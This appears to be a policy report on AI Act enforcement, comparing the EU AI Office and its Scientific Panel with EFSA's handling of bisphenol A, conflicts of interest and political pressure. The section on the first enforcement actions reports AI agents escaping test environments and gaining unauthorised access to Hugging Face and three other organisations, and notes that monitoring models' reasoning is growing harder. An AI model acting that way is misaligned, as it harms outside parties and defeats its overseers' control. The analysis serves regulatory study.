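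2. **Alert: assessment, by the whole panel.** At least a simple majority of the members, 31 out of 60, must support it. Under Article 90 they need only a "reason to suspect" a concrete risk, so they do not have to prove it. The alert sets out the facts and the reasons for concern. It does not have to recommend a remedy.
3. **First response: management, by the AI Office.** The Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information before they do.
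4. **Investigation: assessment, by the AI Office.** The Office informs the AI Board and asks the provider for its test results. It then consults the Board and evaluates the model, using its own staff or independent experts, who can include members of the panel. Suppose the evaluators confirm the study's findings.
5. **Measures: management, by the Commission.** The Office may first negotiate. If the provider offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and end the matter there. Otherwise it can require the safeguards, or restrict or recall the model. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise it on the choice.
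6. **Proceedings: management, by the Commission.** Suppose the provider ignores the order. The Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply and can see the documents on which the findings rely, with confidential passages removed.
7. **Fine: management, by the Commission.** For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

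The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring an order. Article 101 applies to intentional or negligent infringements, so a company that followed all the rules could have to withdraw a model that proves dangerous but would not pay a fine. The need to find an infringement also limits how fast the Commission can act. In an emergency, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, and even keep a model off the market, but only if an initial examination finds that the provider has broken the Act.

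The AI Office has the most freedom in step 3. It must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but the implementing regulation does not require reasons when it closes an alert. Under *Pfizer*, EU institutions must justify departing from scientific advice, but a court can enforce this only if someone sues. Pfizer sued because the Council had withdrawn its product's authorisation. When the Office closes an alert, the provider has no reason to sue, and it is unclear whether anyone else could.

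Step 5 also mixes assessment with decisions, because panel members who warned about the model may then advise the Commission on what to do about it. ECHA and EFSA keep these tasks further apart. The AI panel's three advisers could help the Commission avoid an order that makes no technical sense, but they could also find it harder to be neutral about a risk once they have supported a particular remedy.

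The public may see little of this. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". The publication requirement does not mention qualified alerts by name, and Article 92 does not require the results of an evaluation to be published. Even a provider facing a fine has no right to see the panel's internal documents. The AI Act gives assessment and decision-making to the same institution, as the Red Book advised, but does not require the assessment to be published before a decision, as the Red Book also recommended.

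### The first enforcement actions

The AI Office's first major case began before the Office had its formal powers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported a security incident. *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own unreleased models had caused the incident while the company was testing their hacking abilities. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into the platform. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in another incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Act's duties had applied to providers since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

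OpenAI filed a serious-incident report with the EU, but experts disagree about whether it had to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a training company's blog post, doubts it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Herbosch, a member of the Scientific Panel, argues that the law did require a report in this case but may not in future ones. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office was in contact with the company about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. As long as this is unclear, the AI Office depends partly on companies' willingness to tell it what went wrong.

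Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and describes its approach before August as "very cooperative". Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that does not answer can expect another request and then a fine.

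At a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, the Scientific Panel discussed the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what advanced models do, and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the experts warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

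Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. The report also described a dispute over whether the AI Act applies, since the incidents happened during testing, before the models were on the EU market.

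The Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and calls it a stretch to treat an escape as putting a model into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable when a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

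Scannell's reading of the exemption is the more natural one, but some duties under the Act clearly begin before release. For example, a provider has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will meet the Act's threshold for systemic risk. An analysis summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter goes further and argues that the Act covers systemic risks from hacking abilities throughout a model's life, including its early training, if the provider plans to release it in the EU. The AI Office can ask OpenAI and Anthropic how they manage risk whether or not the Act covers the models that escaped, because both companies have other models on the EU market. A fine for the escapes would depend much more on how the Commission reads the exemption.

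If the Commission is right that the Act applies to a test only after a model has escaped and done harm in the EU, the Office cannot use its powers to check beforehand whether the test environment is secure. A separate scientific agency would face the same limit, because the limit comes from the scope of the Act.

After the October meeting, the panel helped write further questions to the two companies. The AI Office asked them to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk noted. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November to plan its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and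 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Within about six weeks of the special meeting, the scientists' questions were in formal requests that the companies must answer. This is the best evidence so far for keeping the scientists close to the enforcers, and it is the kind of quick contact that James and colleagues wanted for food safety. But the panel worked through the Office's requests. When the panel makes its own requests, the rules allow only a rapporteur and a few contributors to see the replies. In its account of the November meeting, the Commission did not mention whether panel members would see OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers.

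## Can the scientific question be kept apart from the political one?

Moving the AI Office's scientists into a separate body makes sense only if they can answer a scientific question without also answering a political one. Critics of the food and chemicals system doubt that anyone can. Every assessment depends on value judgments that the Codex calls risk assessment policy. These judgments affect whom the law protects and how well, and in practice scientists make many of them.

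### What the critics say

Erik Millstone, a science policy scholar at the University of Sussex, has made this objection for decades. *In regulatory policy-making, how do, and should, science and politics interact?* (Millstone, 2026) describes three models of scientific advice. In the technocratic model, scientists establish the facts and policy follows from them. Millstone rejects this model because facts can show what would happen if a government acted or did nothing, but not which outcome to prefer.

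In the decisionist model, scientists first assess the risk, and politicians then bring in values, interests and practical concerns. EU food law broadly follows this model, which Millstone traces to the Red Book. Its flaw, according to Millstone, is that values enter before the assessment begins. In his own "co-dynamic" model, policy-makers openly set the framing assumptions, scientists work within them, and policy-makers then decide what to do.

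The sweetener saccharin shows how much the assumptions can matter. According to Millstone (2025), estimates of the extra cancers it would cause in the United States, if each person consumed about 70 milligrams a day, ranged from 0.22 to 1,144,000. Researchers had given rats very large doses, and the result depended on how they extrapolated to the small amounts people consume.

Standards of proof matter too. By Millstone's count, EFSA's 2013 review of aspartame, another sweetener, accepted 62 of the 81 studies that found no harm as reliable, but none of the 73 that indicated possible harm. The count can't prove bias, because the studies may have differed in quality. But no politician had set the panel's standard of reliability, and a slightly different one could have changed which findings the panel had to explain.

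Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, reached a similar conclusion in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientists who advise US regulators. These advisers repeatedly faced questions that were neither purely scientific nor purely political, such as how much evidence makes a substance a carcinogen. The parties fight over whether to label such questions "science" or "policy", because the label determines whether scientists or officials decide them. Jasanoff found that advice worked best when scientists and officials negotiated the boundary between them case by case. The most they could hope for was "serviceable truth", knowledge that is scientifically sound and good enough to act on, without making people exposed to a risk wait for certainty that science can't supply.

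Jasanoff and Millstone draw different lessons for institutions. The negotiation Jasanoff describes needs regular contact, which is easier inside one organisation. Millstone's remedy can work with separate bodies, as long as the politicians give the scientists instructions first.

The National Research Council, whose committee wrote the Red Book, returned to the subject twice. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a new committee warned that a technically excellent assessment is useless if it addresses the wrong question. For example, counting deaths gives a child and a 90-year-old equal weight, while counting lost years of life gives the child more. The committee wanted officials, scientists and affected people to settle together which questions and measures to use, and to alternate between analysis and discussion as results came in.

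*Science and Decisions* (2009), which another committee wrote for the US Environmental Protection Agency, kept the Red Book's distinction and warned managers against interfering with the findings. But it advised assessors to begin with the options for reducing a risk and then work out what information is needed to choose among them. The committee also criticised "missing defaults", assumptions that assessors make without stating them. The most important was the assumption that an untested chemical poses no risk.

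### Bisphenol A: one chemical, two limits

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics and in the linings of food cans, and traces of it get into food. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary tolerable daily intake of 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. In April 2023 it cut that to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, the BfR, reviewed much of the same evidence and arrived at 200 nanograms.

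| Assessment | Effect used as the starting point | Starting dose in animals, per kg a day | Tolerable daily intake for people, per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 | Changed kidney weight in mice | 8,960 micrograms | 4,000 nanograms |
| EFSA, 2021 draft | More Th17 immune cells in mice | 0.53 micrograms | 0.04 nanograms |
| EFSA, 2023 | More Th17 immune cells in mice | 0.53 micrograms | 0.2 nanograms |
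| BfR, 2023 | Lower sperm count in rats | 26 micrograms | 200 nanograms |

EFSA's panel explains its calculation in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023). It multiplied the mouse dose by 0.0155 to get an equivalent human dose of 8.2 nanograms. It then divided that by 2.5 in case people are more sensitive than mice, by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, and by 2 for the remaining uncertainty. The result was 0.16 nanograms, which the panel rounded to 0.2.

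Most of the 20,000-fold cut came from the choice of endpoint, the effect in animals from which the calculation starts. The starting dose was about 17,000 times lower than in 2015. A new conversion from mice to people lowered the limit about another fourfold, while a smaller overall uncertainty factor (50, down from 150) raised it threefold.

The endpoint also explains most of the gap with the BfR. Applying EFSA's formula to the BfR's rat dose, with EFSA's conversion factor for rats (0.1656) and the same division by 50, gives about 86 nanograms, which is less than half the BfR's limit but more than 400 times EFSA's.

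In the key experiment behind EFSA's choice of immune cells, pregnant and nursing mice drank water containing BPA. The share of Th17 cells, which play a part in inflammation, in the spleens of their female offspring rose from about 1.2% to 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest. The offspring did not look ill, but EFSA's definition of an adverse effect does not require visible illness, and its panel pointed to evidence linking these cells to conditions such as asthma and psoriasis.

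In its joint report with EFSA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2023) accepts that the cells increased but asks for direct evidence that the increase leads to disease. The two agencies concluded that they could not agree on a limit because their purposes, methods and definitions of "adverse" differ.

Some of this dispute is ordinary science. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* (2023) objects that the mice lived in polycarbonate cages, which can release BPA, so their actual dose is unknown. It also objects that EFSA took its mouse conversion factor from measurements on one or two animals over a single hour, which BfR thinks was enough by itself to make the limit 10 to 100 times too low. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) adds that nobody has independently confirmed the result and that the raw data are unavailable. A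 large US research programme found no inflammation at far higher doses, although EFSA replies that the programme never measured Th17 cells in mice.

*European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* defends EFSA's use of work by independent scientists alongside the standardised studies that industry normally conducts. But the UK's Committee on Toxicity, COT (2026), reviewed the dispute and sided with the BfR. The critics have the better case on the reliability of the mouse experiment, and a good replication could settle that question.

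Replicating a study cannot settle how strongly a change in cells must be linked to disease before a regulator treats it as harm. A regulator that waits for proof of illness will raise fewer false alarms but miss more harms. The COT praised the BfR for avoiding "unnecessary conservatism", but a risk manager is supposed to decide how much caution is necessary.

EFSA's panel also made such a choice in how it handled uncertainty. On average, its experts put the probability that BPA causes relevant harm in animals below their reference point of 8.2 nanograms at 57 to 73%, though individual estimates varied more widely. The panel judged this high enough to justify an extra safety factor. It made the factor just large enough to reach its median estimate, so the true value was as likely to lie above the adjusted figure as below it. To be 95% sure that the true value was not below the adjusted figure,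 the panel would have needed a larger factor.

The BfR used probability distributions instead of fixed factors, and considers its limit protective of 99% of the population with 95% confidence. These percentages measure something different from EFSA's 50%, so they aren't evidence that the BfR was more cautious. But in both cases, scientists decided how much certainty was enough. In its mandate to EFSA, the Commission asked for criteria for selecting and appraising studies, but set no level of confidence.

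Judgments changed even within EFSA. In its 2021 draft, EFSA estimated a probability of about 90% that no other effect was more sensitive than the one on Th17 cells. By the final version, the panel had revised both that judgment and the mouse conversion factor, and the limit rose fivefold, though it was still based on the same experiment.

The choice of limit largely determined the policy. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024), which bans BPA in most materials that touch food, cites EFSA's figure in its reasons for the ban. It also notes that no laboratory method can reliably measure whether packaging releases BPA at so low a level, so the Commission could not simply tighten the existing limit.

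The BfR estimated, using old data and leaving out till receipts, that adults took in 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram a day. That is at least 650 times EFSA's limit, but between 0.65 and about 2 times the BfR's. If the Commission had used the BfR's limit, it could have seriously considered a stricter limit on what packaging releases. The Commission still made some decisions itself, such as allowing exceptions for filter membranes and very large tanks, and extra time for tinned fruit, vegetables and fish.

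### How a choice of figure can decide a case

The same problem can arise in AI even when everyone agrees on the evidence. Suppose the Commission is considering restricting a powerful model, which would cost €200 million and prevent a possible disaster that would cause €50 billion of harm. If the Commission wants the expected benefit to exceed the cost, it would restrict the model when the probability of the disaster is above 0.4%, since 0.4% of €50 billion is €200 million.

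The assessors' central estimate of the probability is 0.3%, and they are 95% confident that the true probability is no higher than 2%. At 0.3% the expected harm is €150 million, so the restriction costs more than it saves. At 2% the expected harm is €1 billion, five times the cost of the restriction. Both figures fairly summarise the same evidence, so an assessor who reports only one of them in effect decides whether the restriction is justified.

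Expected harm should be calculated from the mean, the average over all the values that the assessors consider possible, so a statistician could object to the Commission using either figure. Suppose that 0.3% is the assessors' median and that their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Those high values raise the mean to about 0.58%. The expected harm is then roughly €290 million, and the restriction is worth its cost after all. A "central estimate" can mean either the median or the mean, and in this example the two lead to opposite decisions.

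Using the mean does not remove the policy choice. The mean depends on the shape of the tail, and assessors have almost no data on the tail for an unprecedented disaster. Comparing expected harm with cost is also only one possible rule. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), which a technology industry association supported, lists four aims a regulator might have: to eliminate all risk, to reduce it to an acceptable level, to reduce it until the costs become unbearable, or to balance risk against cost. The 0.4% threshold follows only from the last. A regulator that tolerated no risk would act on any of the three figures, while one that accepted risks below 1% would act only on the 2% figure.

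The assessors could avoid choosing for the Commission by reporting the whole range, their assumptions about the tail and which values lie above 0.4%. To do so, they need to know what the restriction would cost. If the rules keep that information from them, they cannot know that the difference between 0.3% and 0.58% matters. This is a practical reason for the 2009 committee's advice to start from the options.

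### Value choices in testing AI models

AI evaluators already make choices of this kind. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test of dangerous abilities could mean that the model can't do the task or that it won't, and OpenAI counted refusals as successes.

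If a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 70% under OpenAI's rule, which counts refusals as successes, and 40% if refusals count as failures. If the company treats 50% as the sign of a dangerous capability, the choice of rule determines whether the model is judged to have one. OpenAI's rule is more cautious, since someone may later find a way around the refusals, but it will sometimes credit a model with abilities it lacks. Martino Lena objects that the documentation does not say that choosing this rule is a value judgment.

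Deciding when to stop testing raises a similar problem. If evaluators try 300 times to make a model do something dangerous and never succeed, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they need about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even then, the result holds only for the kinds of attack they tried. Evaluators can use statistics to estimate how much doubt remains after each round, but someone has to decide how much doubt is tolerable for a given harm and how long a release should wait.

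OpenAI made another such judgment about oversight when it released Astra despite reporting that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It treated the model's alignment (roughly, its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard and said it would accept no further decline in monitoring. Better tests could measure the decline more accurately but could not show how much of it the public should accept.

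Under the Code of Practice, the provider sets the acceptable level of risk. It must define its risk tiers in advance, in measurable terms based on what the model can do, and then compare its risk estimates with them. It is supposed to release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable by the provider's own criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that fixing the criteria early prevents a company from quietly loosening them when a launch date approaches. The provider must also send the AI Office a report on the model before release, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

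But a model with the same abilities could be acceptable at one company and unacceptable at another. The criteria can also be vague. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for developers in which the unacceptable tier depends partly on "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty". In the invented example, choosing between 0.3% and 2% means deciding what margin is appropriate. The Code requires providers to justify their criteria, although Martino Lena argues that it leaves them much discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

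In the bisphenol A case, EFSA's scientists made policy choices that arguably belonged to the Commission, whereas under the Code, AI companies make such choices. A separate EU agency could check a provider's tests more independently than the AI Office does, but it would still have no public standard of acceptable risk to judge them against.

### Can managers make the choices first?

Defenders of separation can accept nearly all of this criticism. They answer that politicians should settle the value choices openly before the scientists start, as the Codex principles already require, and EFSA's work on pesticides and bees shows that politicians can do this.

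EFSA uses "specific protection goals", which state what an assessment is meant to protect and how much harm is tolerable. Its 2013 guidance on bees treated a reduction of up to 7% in the size of a honeybee colony as negligible, but member states never fully endorsed the guidance. When EFSA revised it, it gave governments several ways of setting the figure, and in June 2021 a majority of agriculture ministers backed 10%. EFSA's scientists used that figure in the new guidance, published in 2023, so people who think 10% is too high can hold those ministers responsible.

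The drawbacks are delay and rigidity. Ministers took eight years to replace the 7% figure. Before reviewing bisphenol A, EFSA wrote a protocol at the Commission's request and consulted the public on it. That made it harder for the panel to pick studies to suit a conclusion. But the protocol largely confined the review to studies from 2013 to 2018, and the BfR and the COT later criticised EFSA for leaving out relevant evidence from other years.

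Risk managers also rarely give such instructions. Millstone says the Commission and national governments are failing to do what they agreed to in the Codex in 2007. One likely reason is that ministers can be blamed if they name an acceptable level of harm, but can claim to be following the science if they wait for a scientific opinion.

Defenders of separation also argue that it makes value choices visible. EU law required EFSA to publish joint reports with the EMA and the BfR on their disagreement, so anyone can read that the agencies define harm differently. If a single department had assessed bisphenol A and drafted the ban, the public might have seen only the ban. This is a good argument for publication and for having more than one assessor, but a weaker one for separating assessors from decision-makers, because the dispute was among assessors and the Commission could publish similar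 reports on its own units' work.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where value choices are unavoidable. Providers would state what they chose at each point and why, which would let outsiders compare companies. The Office would not tell providers what to choose.

A protection goal could go further by specifying how evaluators must count refusals, how much confidence they need before they stop testing, and what probability of a given disaster is too high. The AI Office could seek such rules in the next revision of the Code without creating an agency, but the Code is voluntary, so providers would have to agree to them.

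## Has separation protected the agencies from capture?

A regulator can be captured by companies or by the politicians who oversee it. Separating risk assessment from risk management mainly protects against the politicians, because it moves the scientists out of the institution that makes the decisions. It protects much less against companies, because a separate agency still has to recruit from the small group of specialists whom industry hires and funds.

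The reforms after the BSE crisis removed one way for industry to influence the scientists, by moving them out of the departments responsible for farming and manufacturing. Since then, complaints about industry influence on EFSA have mostly concerned its outside experts and its board.

### Industry ties at the agencies

In 2011 the European Parliament asked the European Court of Auditors to examine how EU agencies handle conflicts of interest. The Court's *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) reports that none of the four agencies audited was managing such conflicts adequately in October 2011. EFSA and the EMA had the most advanced procedures. ECHA had a policy, but it had significant shortcomings for staff and for the board that hears appeals against ECHA's decisions. The aviation safety agency had no policy of its own and did not collect declarations of interest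 from its staff, board or experts.

All four agencies are legally separate from the Commission, so separation cannot explain why some did better than others. The EMA, whose experts weigh benefits alongside risks, did about as well as EFSA, whose experts are supposed to assess only risks. The differences came from how each agency collected and checked declarations of interest. However, the auditors examined procedures and did not test whether any scientific opinion was biased.

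In May 2012 the chair of EFSA's management board, Diána Bánáti, resigned to take a job at the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which food and chemical companies fund. Her move showed how easily people passed between EFSA and an industry-funded body. It doesn't show that any of EFSA's scientific opinions were wrong, because the board oversees the agency's budget and rules but does not write the opinions. In mid-2012 EFSA asked its experts to stop taking part in ILSI's activities, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment Errors* (2017).

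Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, has twice counted how many of EFSA's experts have industry ties. Its report *More than half of experts at the EU food safety authority* (2013), produced with the journalist Stéphane Horel, found that almost 60% of panel members had direct or indirect links with industries that EFSA regulates. In 2017 the group checked 211 experts on ten panels and put the figure at 46%. Both counts relied on the experts' own declarations.

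The 2017 count used these definitions:

| Type of link | Definition | Share of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | In the past five years, the expert or their research team had consultancy fees, research funding or shares from a regulated company | 26.5% |
| Indirect | The expert held a position in an organisation that got more than 20% of its funding from regulated companies | 30.3% |
| Both | | 10.9% |

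The total of about 46% is the sum of the first two figures minus the overlap. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the 2013 method as comparable but less simple, so the fall from 59% to 46% is only a rough measure of progress. The indirect category is also broad, since it includes employees of Fraunhofer, a large German research organisation with substantial private income, regardless of what they work on.

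EFSA took "due note" of the 2013 count and replied that approaches differed, according to the title of its statement as listed in European Sources Online's *Food safety agency faces fresh accusation of industry ties* (2013). EFSA judged most interests against the subject of the expert's own panel, while the campaigners judged them against everything that EFSA regulates. For instance, the vice-chair of the panel on biological hazards sat on the board of a Danish dairy research foundation. Whether that is a conflict depends on whether a tie to one part of the food industry makes an expert too friendly to the rest of it.

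Some of the campaigners' examples do not depend on that dispute. The vice-chair of the pesticides panel, for example, was receiving research money from the pesticide makers' European lobby group. Under its rules at the time, EFSA considered research funding only if it exceeded 25% of the research budget the expert managed.

Neither count tested whether experts with industry ties reached different conclusions from their colleagues. EFSA's later opinions on titanium dioxide and bisphenol A cost manufacturers a great deal, and an agency that simply served industry would be unlikely to have published them. But EFSA published both after it had tightened its rules, and they don't show whether its hundreds of less prominent opinions were free of industry influence.

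### Stricter rules and fewer experts

EFSA adopted a new independence policy in June 2017. The chair of its board said the existing system had already been "robust and effective", according to Food Packaging Forum's *EFSA updates independence policy* (2017). The new policy bars people from its panels for two years after they leave a job in the industry. An early draft exempted research funding from this cooling-off period, but the board removed the exemption, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EFSA independence policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017) acknowledges.

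EFSA's experts must declare their own interests and those of close family members over the previous five years. A scientific unit assesses each declaration and EFSA's legal service then validates it. Industry jobs and financial investments count against an expert if they relate to any part of EFSA's remit. EFSA still judges most other ties, including research funding, only against the work of the group the expert would join. Parliament has repeatedly asked it to judge all interests against its whole remit.

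EFSA hired the consultancy Economisti Associati to evaluate the policy. The consultants interviewed 37 people and surveyed 256 more. *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence* (2023) calls the system robust and reports that EFSA's reputation among the people it deals with had improved a great deal. However, many of those people were EFSA's own staff, board members and experts, who had reason to think well of it.

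The consultants were less impressed by EFSA's checks on whether experts' declarations are accurate. EFSA compares a sample of declarations with documents such as the expert's CV, but doesn't consult outside sources. It found six serious omissions between 2018 and 2022. The low number could mean that nearly all the experts are honest, or that the checks rarely detect false declarations because the same person wrote both documents.

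The policy also made it harder to find experts, especially in fields where private companies fund most innovation. EFSA can grant a waiver when it has no alternative, but did so for only about 0.2% of the declarations it screened in 2022. More often it invites specialists with industry ties to give evidence as "hearing experts", whose role is limited. The consultants warned that judging every interest against EFSA's whole remit, as Parliament wants, would severely reduce its access to the experts it needs.

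By the 2017 count, EFSA would have lost about 97 of its 211 panel members if it had dismissed everyone the campaigners considered to have a conflict of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks EFSA doesn't have to choose between excellence and independence. It would let industry's experts speak at hearings and leave the deliberation and drafting to independent scientists, as the World Health Organization's cancer research agency does. This works when the independent scientists know enough to question what they hear, but it works badly for a new technology that only people with industry ties understand.

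Drug companies make a similar complaint about the EMA. Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reports that EFPIA, their European federation, fears strict rules will worsen a shortage of specialists. EFPIA has an interest in looser rules because its members fund and employ many of the people whom strict rules exclude.

Loose conflict-of-interest rules also carry a legal risk. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) cites *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, a March 2024 case in which a company successfully challenged a decision because of doubts about the impartiality of the experts behind it. An AI model provider could use the same argument against the Commission, wherever the Commission's scientific advisers work.

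EFSA revised its policy again in June 2024. Staff of national bodies that do the same work as EFSA's working groups must now follow the same independence rules, and EFSA's executive director checks board members' declarations (EFSA 2024). Previously, the board checked its own members' conflicts of interest. The new arrangement is stricter but a little awkward, because the board appoints the director. The detailed rules for experts followed in March 2025 (Venier 2025, *EFSA Independence Framework*).

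### What the agencies' political masters can do

EFSA has published opinions that caused difficulties for the Commission and national governments, such as its limit for bisphenol A and its 2013 guidance on bees. But scientists can also give unwelcome advice without a separate agency. In 1998, a committee inside the Commission with only functional separation contradicted the Commission by seeing no case for banning virginiamycin, and Pfizer used the committee's opinion in court.

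Published opinions are also an incomplete test, because political pressure can come before an assessment begins. The Commission can avoid an awkward answer by not asking EFSA the question or by asking a narrower one. EFSA can still take up the subject itself, but only if it has staff and money to spare.

The EU's budget provides most of that money, and Parliament has used its power over the accounts to push the agencies away from industry. In 2012 it postponed approving the 2010 accounts of EFSA and the EMA, partly because it was dissatisfied with how they handled conflicts of interest. Parliament could use the same power to punish an agency for a scientific opinion that a majority of MEPs disliked.

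Governments also have a larger role in running EFSA than they once did. At the time of the 2012 audit, the board had 15 members, chosen for their experience and scientific background. A later reform gave every member state a seat. Venier notes that the seven board members who oversaw the latest revision of the independence policy included officials from a German ministry, a Dutch ministry and the Commission's health department, as well as a member representing Parliament. The board does not decide what the scientific panels conclude, but it chooses the director from a list the Commission proposes.

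The rules on conflicts of interest hardly address this kind of influence. Economisti Associati found that the 2017 policy did not explicitly mention national interests or political pressure, and various people it consulted thought this risk was growing as EFSA gave more work to national bodies. It recommended naming both in the policy, but admitted that they are hard to screen for. Experts can declare consultancy fees on a form much more easily than they can declare that their ministry would prefer a particular answer.

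### AI experts and AI companies

The AI Office's Scientific Panel faces the same trade-off in a field where companies employ many of the leading researchers. ICCL warned the Commission in September 2024 that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. It argued that conflicts of interest cannot be managed and must be eliminated, and that the EU funds enough excellent academics to fill the panel with people who have no such conflicts.

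That last claim is doubtful. The letter gives no count of independent AI experts, and it quotes an American competition official who said that truly neutral academics were becoming rare in many fields. If so, it would be hard to assemble a panel of 60 without industry ties. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) describes advanced expertise on AI risks as scarce worldwide.

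Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, takes a more permissive view in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He writes that the best people in the field often have research grants from companies or contracts for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). He considers such ties acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. He also thinks national quotas further narrow the choice of experts.

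The Commission excluded current employees of AI providers from the panel but set no cooling-off period. At least two of the panel's 60 members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Brundage left in October 2024, about 19 months before his appointment, so a two-year rule like EFSA's would have kept him off the panel at first. Hilton left earlier and would have qualified. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

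None of this shows that these members favour the companies. Former employees can be among a company's best-informed critics, and Hilton signed a public letter in 2024 calling for stronger protection for people who warn about risks at AI companies. A stricter rule would exclude many of the people who know how a leading company tests its models, because they have usually either worked there or needed its permission to test the models.

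Money can also reach experts indirectly. In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel after Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). The 20% test that Corporate Europe Observatory applied to EFSA would probably miss such ties, because it counts funding from regulated companies but not from their investors. A useful declaration of interests for AI experts would have to cover who funds their employers and what else those funders own.

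### Trade threats and the Google fines

The best-documented political pressure on the Commission's digital enforcement concerns its cases against Google. These cases fall under competition law and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, but the Commission also enforces the AI Act.

In September 2025 the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, was about to fine Google over its advertising technology. MLex reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's team shelved the decision at the last minute, after the trade commissioner, who was negotiating with Washington, opposed it. The Commission imposed the fine later that month. The fine was $3.5 billion, and President Trump threatened new tariffs in response, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026).

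A second case, against Google, took longer. Handelsblatt and another outlet reported that von der Leyen had personally stopped a fine officials had already planned (heise online, *Halt of Google fine?*). The Austrian newspaper Der Standard reported in May 2026 that the case had been complete for some time and that von der Leyen was holding back the announcement to avoid antagonising Trump (PPC Land, *EU set to hit Google with record DMA fine before summer recess*, 2026). More than thirty civil society groups called this a capitulation.

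The Commission fined Google €890 million on 23 July 2026, while Washington was preparing another round of tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). The next day, Trump threatened a tariff investigation over EU penalties on American technology companies (DW, 2026). The threats appear to have delayed both fines but did not prevent either. Outsiders cannot tell whether they made the fines smaller.

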